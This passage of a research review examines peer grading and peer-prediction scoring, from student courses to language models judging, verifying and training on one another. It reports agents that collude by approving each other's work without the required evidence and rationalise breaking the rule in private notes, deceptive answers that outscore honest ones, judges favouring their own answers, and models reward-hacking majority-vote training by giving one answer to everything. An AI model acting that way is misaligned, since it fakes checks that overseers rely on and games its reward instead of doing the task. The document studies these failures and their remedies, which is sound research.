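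These findings also suggest why the two courses gave different results. Because Piech and colleagues compared consensus grades with the crowd's average, a flaw that the whole crowd missed did not count as an error. They chose this standard because they thought staff and students differed mainly where the marking criteria were ambiguous, which is plausible for a website design. In an algorithms course, a proof with a gap is wrong even if 160 students rate it highly. Hamburg's models also had to beat a mean as their baseline, while the design course's models had to beat only a median.

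Sajjadi and colleagues also tried rankings in place of grades. On all but one exercise sheet, they derived the rankings from the students' numerical grades, and the methods that used only this order did worse than averaging the grades. On the remaining sheet, students ranked five solutions directly. Many said afterwards that they had made less effort because a ranking was easier to produce quickly than a set of grades. Simply counting how many others each solution had beaten worked as well as the elaborate statistical methods on one of the two exercises, and better on the other.

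### Do better students grade better?

PeerRank and similar methods depend on students who do the work well also grading it well. Piech and colleagues found such a link, but it did not hold among the very best students. Students whose homework was about 0.75 standard deviations above average graded more accurately than those 1.75 above it ($p = 0.04$). The strongest students graded the worst submissions too harshly, and the weakest graded the best ones too generously. Graders were least biased on work about as good as their own.

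Students who graded very quickly were unreliable and slightly generous. The most accurate graders took about 20 minutes on most assignments. Those who took much longer were less accurate, perhaps because they had trouble understanding the submission.

In the last two rows of the table, a model that infers reliability from the grader's own work score had an error about 2% smaller than one that estimates reliability separately. This suggests that a weighting method gains little from using the link, given that doing so makes one student's result depend on the results of others.

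In Hamburg the link was weaker still. The correlation between a student's homework grade and the average size of her grading errors, after correction for bias, was −0.10. Students did the homework in groups, so the grade may be a poor measure of individual ability. With final exam marks instead, the correlation was −0.28, so exam marks accounted for about 8% of the differences in accuracy. Sajjadi and colleagues also weighted the peer grades by the graders' exam marks, but the result was still not significantly better than the unweighted mean.

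Students who did better on the exam also gave slightly lower grades (a correlation of −0.26). Sajjadi and colleagues think these students found more of the mistakes, not that they had higher standards. If so, software that treats the lower grades as harshness and adds the points back would reverse correct deductions by the best graders.

The small philosophy course, where weighting by test marks helped so much, now looks like an exception. The Hamburg and design courses had far more grades. Test marks may predict grading skill better in some subjects than others, but a teacher would need to check before relying on them.

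### How well rewards measure grading

A grader score that counts towards a mark needs measurement integrity, so that it matches the quality of the student's grading.

The earlier peer prediction example shows how much scoring rules can differ in how well they track ability. As before, 80% of papers are good and the rest are bad. Ann judges 90% of them correctly and Ben 80%. Each grades 50 papers, and a third grader, who is right 90% of the time, serves as the reference for rules that need one. The table shows how often Ann scores higher than Ben under each rule.

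| What the rule rewards | Ann's expected lead per paper | Chance that Ann is ahead after 50 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the known answer | 0.10 | 92% |
| Matching the other grader | 0.08 | 83% |
| Matching the other grader, minus chance agreement | 0.05 | 66% |

Simple matching measures Ann's and Ben's grading ability much better than a score that subtracts chance agreement, because the subtraction requires a second comparison that adds more random noise. But under simple matching, someone who writes "good" on every paper without reading it has the same expected reward as Ben.

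Burrell and Schoenebeck found a similar conflict when they compared many rules. They simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in bias and in how carefully they looked, but all reported honestly. They then checked whether each student's total reward over 1 to 15 assignments reflected her squared error, for example whether the rewards separated the better half of the graders from the worse half and ranked the graders correctly.

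The simplest rule, which penalizes the squared distance from the average grade, did best, along with a version that first corrects for estimated bias. With enough assignments, their rewards correlated almost perfectly with the graders' errors. Most peer prediction rules, including correlated agreement, did poorly. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that such rules often need a lot of data and produce rewards with high variance. Kong's determinant rule gave everyone a reward of 0 until Burrell and Schoenebeck modified it.

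Two peer prediction rules did better. Both estimate each student's bias and reliability with a statistical model like that of Piech and colleagues. They then reward a pair of grades according to how much more likely that pair is when two students grade the same paper than when they grade different papers. Because the model builds in what is known about graders, there is less to estimate from a handful of grades.

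The results were similar but noisier for almost 11,000 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The five best rules on average were the same as in the simulations: the two squared-error rules, the two model-based rules and plain output agreement.

This test somewhat favours the squared-error rules, which reward closeness to the consensus. The "true" grades in the data came partly from instructors and partly from the Vancouver algorithm, so they are themselves partly a consensus.

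To test how easily students could game the rules, Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 100 in which some graded strategically. They switched one honest student to the same strategy and recorded how many places she gained in the ranking of graders. Adding random noise to her grades never helped. Under the squared-error rules, she gained by moving her grades halfway towards the class average, almost regardless of how many others did so. Giving every paper a 10 raised her rank under most of the rules the researchers examined closely, once enough classmates did it.

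Burrell and Schoenebeck found one model-based rule under which students gained essentially nothing, on average, by switching to any of the strategies tested. The rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It measured grading quality better than most other rules but not as well as the squared-error rules, so it reduced the conflict between accuracy and resistance to gaming without removing it. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested only a few simple strategies and left out signals that take little effort to observe, such as an essay's length.

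### Twelve models with nothing at stake

With language models, researchers can test peer scores against known answers on a larger scale. In the study by Margalit and colleagues, each of twelve models wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. This produced 55,440 judgments, excluding the scores models gave their own answers. The judges saw the answers in random order and without names.

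The same models also answered 264 questions from TruthfulQA and 611 school mathematics problems, and judged the answers. Peer scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on the mathematics problems. The models' scores for their own answers tracked accuracy much less closely on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.538.

These figures are imprecise because they are based on twelve models. The approximate 95% interval is 0.69 to 0.97 for the peer scores on TruthfulQA and −0.05 to 0.85 for the self-scores. On mathematics, the rank correlation was 0.763, but most models were close to full marks, which makes their order harder to determine.

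The models received no reward or penalty for their grading in this study, so a model gained nothing by marking down a rival or agreeing with the majority. The high correlations show that a panel of models can identify which of its members answer more questions correctly, but not how the same models would grade if their verdicts determined a grader score, or after training on such a score.

Even without an incentive, the judges had habits that a designer has to correct. Margalit and colleagues repeated the judging with the names visible, and again with names hidden but the answers in a fixed order:

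- Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers gave them, though a few were neutral or harsher on themselves. Hiding names may not prevent this, since a model could still recognise its own style.
- Visible names raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others.
- The answer in the first position scored 0.39 points more than it did in random order. One particular model always held that position, so the effect may belong partly to that model.
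- Judges differed a lot in severity, and the models with the highest peer scores tended to be the harshest judges (a correlation of −0.685, again from only twelve models).

On average, the models scored only 0.04 points higher on questions they had written than on other models' questions, although Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower.

Peer scores matched human opinion less well on individual answers. One of the researchers graded 600 answers to the models' own questions. On the 540 answers for which Margalit and colleagues could compare these grades with the average peer scores, the correlation was 0.52. About 90% of the answers that the researcher could assess scored at least 7 out of 10, and judges have to make fine distinctions when most answers are good. Errors by the only human grader also lower the correlation.

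The audit may contain a case of shared error. Eleven answers accepted a false premise about a conference. Each model answered every question once, so if all eleven answers were to the same question, eleven of the twelve models made the same error. The same twelve models then served as the judges.

### Agreement about the best answers

Judges may agree with each other without being right. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three outside judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. They repeated this at eleven temperatures, a setting that controls randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

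The judges ranked the 32 models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. When they scored one model's answers to different tasks, the correlation between two judges averaged only 0.72. Part of this gap is expected, because the models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, which gave the judges large differences to agree on, and averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the noise. A panel can therefore be good enough to rank models but too noisy to decide which of two answers is better.

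The judges also agreed less about models with higher average scores (a correlation of −0.513 across the 32 models). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 7.77, and the judges' scores for its answers correlated at only 0.62. Song and colleagues think judges rely on surface features such as formatting and a confident tone, which are enough to recognise bad writing but don't separate good answers from excellent ones.

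There is a simpler possible explanation. If two judges make independent errors with variance $E$, and the quality of a model's answers varies with variance $V$, the expected correlation between the judges is

$$\frac{V}{V+E}.$$

With $E = 1$, agreement is 0.8 when $V$ is 4 and only 0.6 when $V$ is 1.5, although the judges are equally accurate in both cases. Agreement may therefore be lower for good models because their answers vary less in quality. The worst model, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, also fits this explanation. It averaged 1.22, so nearly all its answers were bad, and agreement on them was 0.60, among the lowest. If the judges had relied on surface features, agreement on those answers would have been expected to be high.

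Song and colleagues have more direct evidence of shared mistakes in individual cases. One task asked for an investment pitch for an education start-up in China. The answer proposed a for-profit tutoring business for schoolchildren, which China had banned in 2021. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its professional form. When they were asked to recall relevant knowledge before grading, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

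This procedure, in which the judges also wrote their own grading criteria, lowered agreement in every condition tested. For DeepSeek-R1's answers, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was an illusion, but judges who use different criteria will disagree more even if each applies them well. In a further test, giving the judges the same five headings, such as content and style, raised their agreement from 0.22 to 0.54 on one model's answers and from 0.25 to 0.70 on another's. The study had no human grades, so it can't establish which set of scores was more accurate.

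Shared mistakes are still a problem when a designer scores judges by agreement. If only GPT had marked the pitch down because of the ban, it would have received the lowest grader score of the three.

### Judges who can see what others said

Independent errors average out, so a panel loses some of its value if its members read each other's opinions before judging. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) measured how peers' opinions affect both the answers and the judging. A small open model answered a question, read what six supposed peers had said, and answered again. The judges then rated the second answer twice, once on its own and once with the peers' comments in view.

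Peers' answers had a large effect on the model's answers, and wrong peers had more effect than correct ones. On TruthfulQA, the estimated support for a particular wrong answer averaged 14% when the model simply answered twice, 33% after six peers had backed that answer, and 9% after six peers had given the correct one.

Seeing the comments also changed how the judges rated an identical answer, but in different directions. Mistral 7B tended to rate it higher when the peers were right and lower when they were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o, did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings hardly changed on TruthfulQA. The judges therefore did not simply copy the majority. A teacher or engineer who shows graders the earlier grades can't predict how a grader's ratings will shift without testing that grader.

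Guerra and colleagues also had four open models rate answers already known to be right or wrong, on a scale from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled. Much of the judges' error therefore came from not knowing the answer, as it did among the Hamburg students. Current models know more than these small ones did, but any judge will be least reliable on questions it couldn't answer itself.

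### Whether weights help a panel of models

Models can grade thousands of answers, so software has far more data for estimating their reliability than it has for students. Chen, Ji and colleagues used this to choose between answers (*Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, 2025). Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the same questions and scored all the answers, and the software picked the answer with the highest consensus score.

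In the weighted version, the software estimates how often each judge gives each score to answers of a given true quality. Like the Vancouver algorithm, it alternates between estimating how the judges score and estimating the true scores. A judge that often confuses good answers with bad ones has less influence on the result, and the software can correct for a judge that is merely too generous.

| Test | Best single model | Plain average of judges | Weighted |
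|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 75.3 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 69.3 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 27.6 | 30.4 | 30.2 |

Across the four tests, the plain average had a mean score of 67.4 and the weighted version 67.8. Weighting helped noticeably only on harder mathematics and made the result slightly worse on instructions. How the judges saw the answers mattered much more. In a smaller test, the average result rose from 59.7 when judges scored one answer at a time to 66.8 when they scored answers in overlapping groups of three, in both orders.

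The same study allows a check of PeerRank's assumption. Qwen2.5 gave the best answers on average, followed by Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. When each model judged alone, Llama 3.1 chose the best answers (66.4), followed by Qwen2.5 (65.5), Mistral (64.7) and Qwen2 (62.1). The rank correlation between answering and judging skill was exactly 0. Four models are too few to settle whether the two skills are related, but weights based on answering skill would have given Llama 3.1, the best judge, less influence than Qwen2, the worst.

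In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank one another's answers as well as their own. The researchers combined the rankings with several voting rules, without estimating reliability. They preferred the Kemeny–Young method, which looks for the order that conflicts with the fewest of the judges' opinions about pairs of answers. They compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models' answers they prefer.

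On a set of general questions, the Kemeny–Young ranking for a single question had a median correlation of 0.571 with the human ranking, compared with 0.371 for the best single judge. The means were closer, at 0.367 and 0.313, and the Kemeny–Young results varied more from question to question than those of any single judge. Plain averaging had a mean of 0.300, slightly below the best single judge. Some disagreement is unavoidable because Gao, Liu and colleagues compared the ranking for each question with the same overall human ranking, and the best model doesn't give the best answer every time.

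The panel matched the human voters more closely over whole sets of questions. On school mathematics, it ordered only one of the fifteen pairs of models differently from the voters. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with only 0.32 for the models' measured accuracy on the same problems. Human voters also respond to clarity and style, so a ranking can match theirs closely without tracking correctness as closely.

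Gao, Liu and colleagues also conclude that their method reduces self-preference. On the general questions, all six models ranked themselves 0.1 to 0.9 places higher than their peers ranked them. Leaving out the models' opinions of themselves moved no model by more than about 0.3 places in the Kemeny–Young ranking. But the first figures reflect a model's opinion on its own, while the second reflects the same opinion as one of six. A plain average would also shrink the effect to a sixth. For the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, leaving out its opinion of itself would have caused a shift of 0.07 places with an average and caused one of 0.31 with Kemeny–Young. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shift would have been 0.15 places with an average and was 0.04 with Kemeny–Young.

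## Language models rewarded for judging or predicting one another

The twelve models that Margalit and colleagues studied received no reward for their verdicts. A language model that is rewarded can adapt in two ways. During a long interaction, it can adjust its verdicts based on which earlier ones earned points. Developers can also train the model on the reward, which changes the model itself.

### A game in which accepting unseen work pays

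*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, September 2026) describes a peer-verification game that two agents play over ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as checking code for a bug. The agents then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. Every verdict that matches the truth earns both agents 10 points. They learn which verdicts were right, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

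The instructions allow an agent to accept only on the basis of the other agent's complete, unsummarised work log. In the main version of the game, agents cannot send complete logs, because the messages hold about 1,000 characters in total and a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000. An agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. Across ten models, both agents accepted anyway at some point in 93.6% of runs.

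Stronger models were no better at resisting. Luo and colleagues rescored the published transcripts for ten of the task sequences. Both agents accepted in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B, 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 82% with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks.

The scoring explains why. Suppose the other agent's work is right with probability $p$. Accepting it unseen earns $10p$ points on average, and rejecting it unseen earns $10(1-p)$. The model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting its work unseen earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting it about 1.3.

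An obvious fix is to penalise an agent for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues calculate the necessary penalty on a scale where a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and accepting bad work costs an extra $\lambda$. Without the log, the expected rewards are

$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-p.$$

Rejecting is better only if

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

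The table also converts the penalty into the game's own points, where a wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one 10.

| Share of work that is right | Accepting unseen earns | Rejecting earns | Penalty needed ($\lambda$) | The same in game points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 5 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 57 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 | 180 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 | 980 |

The penalty has to grow without limit as the agents get better at their tasks. A designer would have to know $p$ and keep adjusting the penalty as $p$ changed. Very large penalties for rare events also make training unstable, because a few episodes dominate the training signal.

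In the first episode, Qwen3.6-27B followed the rule, rejected the work, and usually learned that its verdict was wrong. By the sixth episode, every copy had accepted work without the log at least once. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted unseen work. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it in the next episode 64% of the time after writing such a note, compared with 11% after other notes.

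The resulting verdicts were almost no help in telling faulty work from correct work. When the log could not be sent, untrained Qwen3.6-27B accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces (81%) and 124 of 174 correct ones (71%), based on counts inferred from Luo and colleagues' percentages.

### Whether to call it collusion

Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive when both agents accept the work without seeing the log. The agents don't need to conspire, because an agent that accepts unseen work gains 7.4 points on average even if the other rejects everything. Accepting is also a sensible guess, since the work is right 87% of the time.

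A cautious agent in this game has no way to report that it cannot tell whether the work is right. The rule requires it to reject when the evidence is missing, but the scoring counts a rejection as a claim that the work is wrong. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed".

But the agents' instructions are to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the reward doesn't excuse breaking the rule. The agents' behaviour in the first episode suggests that they understood this. Anyone who relied on their approval would also believe that a check had taken place.

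Cahyono found open agreements in 5 of 15 Gemini pairs, 4 of 15 DeepSeek pairs and none of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. In one run, a Gemini agent proposed that both should accept if their conclusions seemed reasonable. Under a broad definition that includes learned habits, all these cases count as collusion, with or without an agreement, because both agents gain and neither has made the required check. In the ordinary sense, only the pairs that made an agreement colluded, and "learned rule-breaking" describes the rest more accurately.

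Separating two agents may stop them from conspiring, but an agent that has learned to accept summaries can keep accepting them from a new partner.

### After the reward stops

Cahyono tested this with a shorter version of the game that had only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. He let pairs play until both agents had accepted work without seeing it in two episodes, then saved their histories. This let him resume the same history several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 saved histories per model. In the last three rows, the reward had also stopped without notice.

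| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unseen acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
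| All memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted. So the reward started the mutual acceptance, and the agents' memory kept it going after the reward stopped. By then, neither accepting nor rejecting earned anything. The original instruction was the only remaining reason to reject, and most agents did not follow it.

The penalty is a harder test because it reverses the incentive. If an agent loses 10 points for every unseen acceptance, it can earn at most 0 by accepting and at least 0 by rejecting, however good the other agent's work is. But the unexplained penalty had no clear effect over four episodes. The agents saw only a lower total and may not have worked out why it was lower.

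The private notes mattered less here than one might expect from the link between notes and verdicts in Shi and colleagues' transcripts. The notes may help an agent persuade itself to make its first acceptance, then become unnecessary once the record contains other acceptances it can repeat.

If the reward had stopped, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended joint acceptance because the new agent always rejected. The experienced agent still accepted unseen work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the table's order. If the reward continued, joint acceptance returned. Within five episodes, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent had accepted together twice in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs accepted together twice within five episodes in every run, even when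 both agents were fresh.

The agents could still check work. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, experienced agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They seem to have learned to accept a summary when they cannot get the log, which is less alarming than a tendency to approve everything. His figures may overstate how persistent the habit is, because he used only pairs that had formed it within ten episodes.

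### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues' remedy, PROVE, leaves the game's misleading points in place but trains the model on a different reward:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Full log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is always better when the model doesn't have the log, so the designer doesn't need to know how often the work is right. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, which gives the model a reason to obtain the log. A program cuts the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as received if at least 99% of them appear in the messages.

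The other difficulty is deciding which actions to credit. A run contains hundreds of calls to the model but only a few verdicts. PROVE compares each call with the same call in parallel runs. A verdict receives its own reward, a message receives the average reward of both verdicts, and a private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls that work on the agent's own task receive 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

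Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. Joint acceptance without the log fell from 65% of episodes to 1%. Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −5.2 to +4.0 points. The reward for task-solving calls seems to matter, since after four rounds of training a version without it solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

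The trained agents rejected more, so they were told more than three times as often as the untrained agents that a rejection was wrong. They relaxed the rule in their notes in 32% of cases, down from 78%, and acted on only 9% of the notes that relaxed it, down from 72%. They still tended to reject when the rule was reworded, when the message limit was shorter or longer, and when an untrained partner kept accepting unseen work.

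PROVE rewards the arrival of evidence, which doesn't guarantee that the model reads it. Once the log has arrived, a model that accepts without opening it still receives an average reward of $0.87 - 0.13 = 0.74$, compared with 1 for a model that reads it perfectly.

The results suggest that this gap matters. Luo and colleagues report that the trained model rejected 70.4% of faulty work, up from 25.0%, but this figure combines games in which the log could and could not be sent. When the log could not be sent, the trained model rejected nearly everything. The games in which it could be sent are a better test of judgment. Their percentages imply that the model accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces after training, compared with 18 of 26 before. Training seems to have made the model only slightly better at spotting bad work, although it now follows the rule much better.

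The method also needs evidence that a program can check and the agents cannot forge, such as a complete log or a passed test, rather than a persuasive argument in an essay. So far, Luo and colleagues have trained one model in one game with two agents.

### Scoring answers by what they help predict

When no program can check the evidence, developers can turn to peer prediction. In the scheme that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested, several models answer the same question. A separate language model, the "expert", estimates how likely one of the answers is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer that receives the score, $A_t$ the answer to predict and $P_j$ the probability that expert $j$ gives, the score is

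$$\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t).$$

An answer that doubles the expert's probability for another answer earns 0.69, and one that halves it loses 0.69. The software repeats this calculation for every pair of answers and every expert, and adds up the scores. The expert can also earn a score for accurate forecasts, but Qiu and colleagues did not use that score in their experiments.

As in Miller and colleagues' original rule, the software uses one report to forecast another. A language model makes the forecast, so nobody has to list the possible answers and their probabilities in advance. This lets the method score answers that contain several hundred words of reasoning.

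#### What the theorem assumes

If all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs about which answers go together, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues recognise that the shared beliefs are unrealistic. They prove a second theorem for agents whose beliefs differ but come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough experts ($m$) and participants ($n$):

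$$\min(m,n) \ge 16R\,\log\!\left(R+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $R$ is $I_0+L_0$ divided by $\epsilon$. Here $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and $L_0$ limits how much the agents' beliefs differ. An agent can gain at most $\epsilon$ by deviating, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers.

With $I_0+L_0=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and four possible answers, the theorem requires 720 experts and 720 participants. For free text of about 1,000 characters, it requires roughly 800,000 of each. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. Small groups may work, but this theorem doesn't show that they do. Both theorems cover only deviations by a single agent, so neither rules out collusion.

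#### The training result

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used peer prediction, with SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters, as the expert, to select a better and a worse answer for each of 120,000 pairs, and trained Llama to prefer the better ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, and worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

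Two details limit the result. Only one of the four copies of Llama that gave the answers had instructions to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority. The training also repaired a model that had learned to deceive, but it changed an ordinary Llama model very little and did not make it noticeably more truthful.

#### Why a weak expert can help

Stronger deceptive models can fool a model that simply rates their answers. In one set of tests, such judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

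Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears an informant. A false statement from the informant damages a weak juror's predictions much more than a clever juror's, because the clever juror can work out most of the case alone.

This advantage has a drawback. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores tracked whether an answer was correct, using three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B as participants.

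| Size of expert or judge (billion parameters) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Correlation with correctness, direct judging | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, correct answers tended to receive lower peer-prediction scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues correctly note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, but this doesn't explain a negative correlation. A capable expert may already expect the right answer, so reading it adds little. A developer who upgraded the expert could therefore reward mistakes.

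Scores looked better when averaged over whole subjects. With a 7B expert and participants of 8B to 405B parameters, these averages had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

The advantage of small experts wasn't consistent either. Qiu and colleagues also measured how often an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive one. The rate was highest, at 81%, with a 7B expert and a 1.5B participant. With a 3B expert and a 7B participant, the honest copy scored higher only 44% of the time, which is below chance.

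#### When deceivers are half the group

Long answers by similar models may predict one another because they share a style or a false premise. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the method on groups of different models and on groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive members. It still worked when the expert was small enough.

With a 7B expert and four Llama 3.1 8B participants, one deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36B expert, honest participants scored higher than two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. With this smaller expert, a participant that switched to deception on its own lowered its score on average, whatever the others did. This fits the theorem, which is about one participant switching while the others stay the same. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers for training compares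 participants with one another, and a group of deceivers can outscore honest participants even if each deceiver would have scored higher by being honest.

### Agreement with a model's own majority

Developers can also use a consensus rule in which repeated attempts by the same model replace the peers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common final answer as correct, gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it and 0 to the rest, and trained the model on these rewards.

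Rewarding a model for matching the majority answer among its own attempts works at first because that answer is right more often than a single attempt. On two of three training sets, the model's best results on new problems matched those from training with the true answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the model improved for about 400 to 600 steps and reached 75% of the final performance of training with the true answers. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward jumped. It wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which maximized its reward because identical answers always agree.

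Later researchers saw the same thing in other models. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions. In its reasoning, the model reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams for one problem and the correct formula for another, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and received the full reward.

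*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards that a model can compute from its own answers, including measures of confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell under every reward. The researchers conclude that such rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, and that when accuracy collapses depends more on how good those preferences are than on the training settings.

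#### More votes don't correct a wrong majority

Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. With three attempts, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and with 31 attempts it is wrong about 87% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Extra attempts make the model's more common answer more likely to win the vote, whether it is right or wrong, and the votes alone don't show which it is.

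Training then makes the imbalance worse. Let $p$ be the probability of one of the two answers. With three attempts, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

as Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows. The push is positive above one half and negative below it, so the model becomes more certain of whichever answer it already prefers. Wrong majorities are also more common on hard problems, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

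This would explain a model that becomes confidently wrong on some problems, but not one that answers "1" to all of them.

#### Why the mistakes sometimes cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that wrong majority labels do little harm early in training. Each training step adds up the changes from hundreds of problems and applies the sum to the whole model. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The changes from wrong labels largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions, while those from correct labels add up.

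In five models, after correction for sampling noise, the average change produced by majority labels pointed in the same direction as the change produced by true answers. In one model, reversing 20% of the true labels at random left the direction intact, with a cosine of about 1. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine to 0.29. When the rule reversed more than 30% of the labels, the cosine was negative, so training would have made the model worse. The harm came from shared errors, as it does in peer grading when a whole class misses the same gap in a proof.

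Training with true answers still gave better results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single attempts on a standard mathematics test had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with true answers. When the answer was chosen by majority vote over 64 attempts, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points. Training with majority labels mainly made the model give its most common answer more often. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors in successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated faster than unrelated errors would.

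Ding's theory describes how a small shared error could grow into a collapse. Some of a model's parameters affect only a few problems, while others favour an answer such as "1" on all of them. With $N$ training problems, each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training signal and settles slowly. The shared preference collects its signal from every problem, so it grows at a speed that doesn't depend on $N$. A larger training set therefore gives it more time to grow before the individual problems have settled. In the model, collapse begins at roughly

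$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial shared error, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. (These are not the $\delta$ and $\lambda$ of the earlier formulas.) In Ding's simulations, collapse began when $\lambda^2 N G$ reached about 2.6. If the model starts by preferring one answer to the other by 62% to 38%, $G$ is about 0.51. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 then gives a limit of about 500 problems, and a $\lambda$ of 0.2 about 125.

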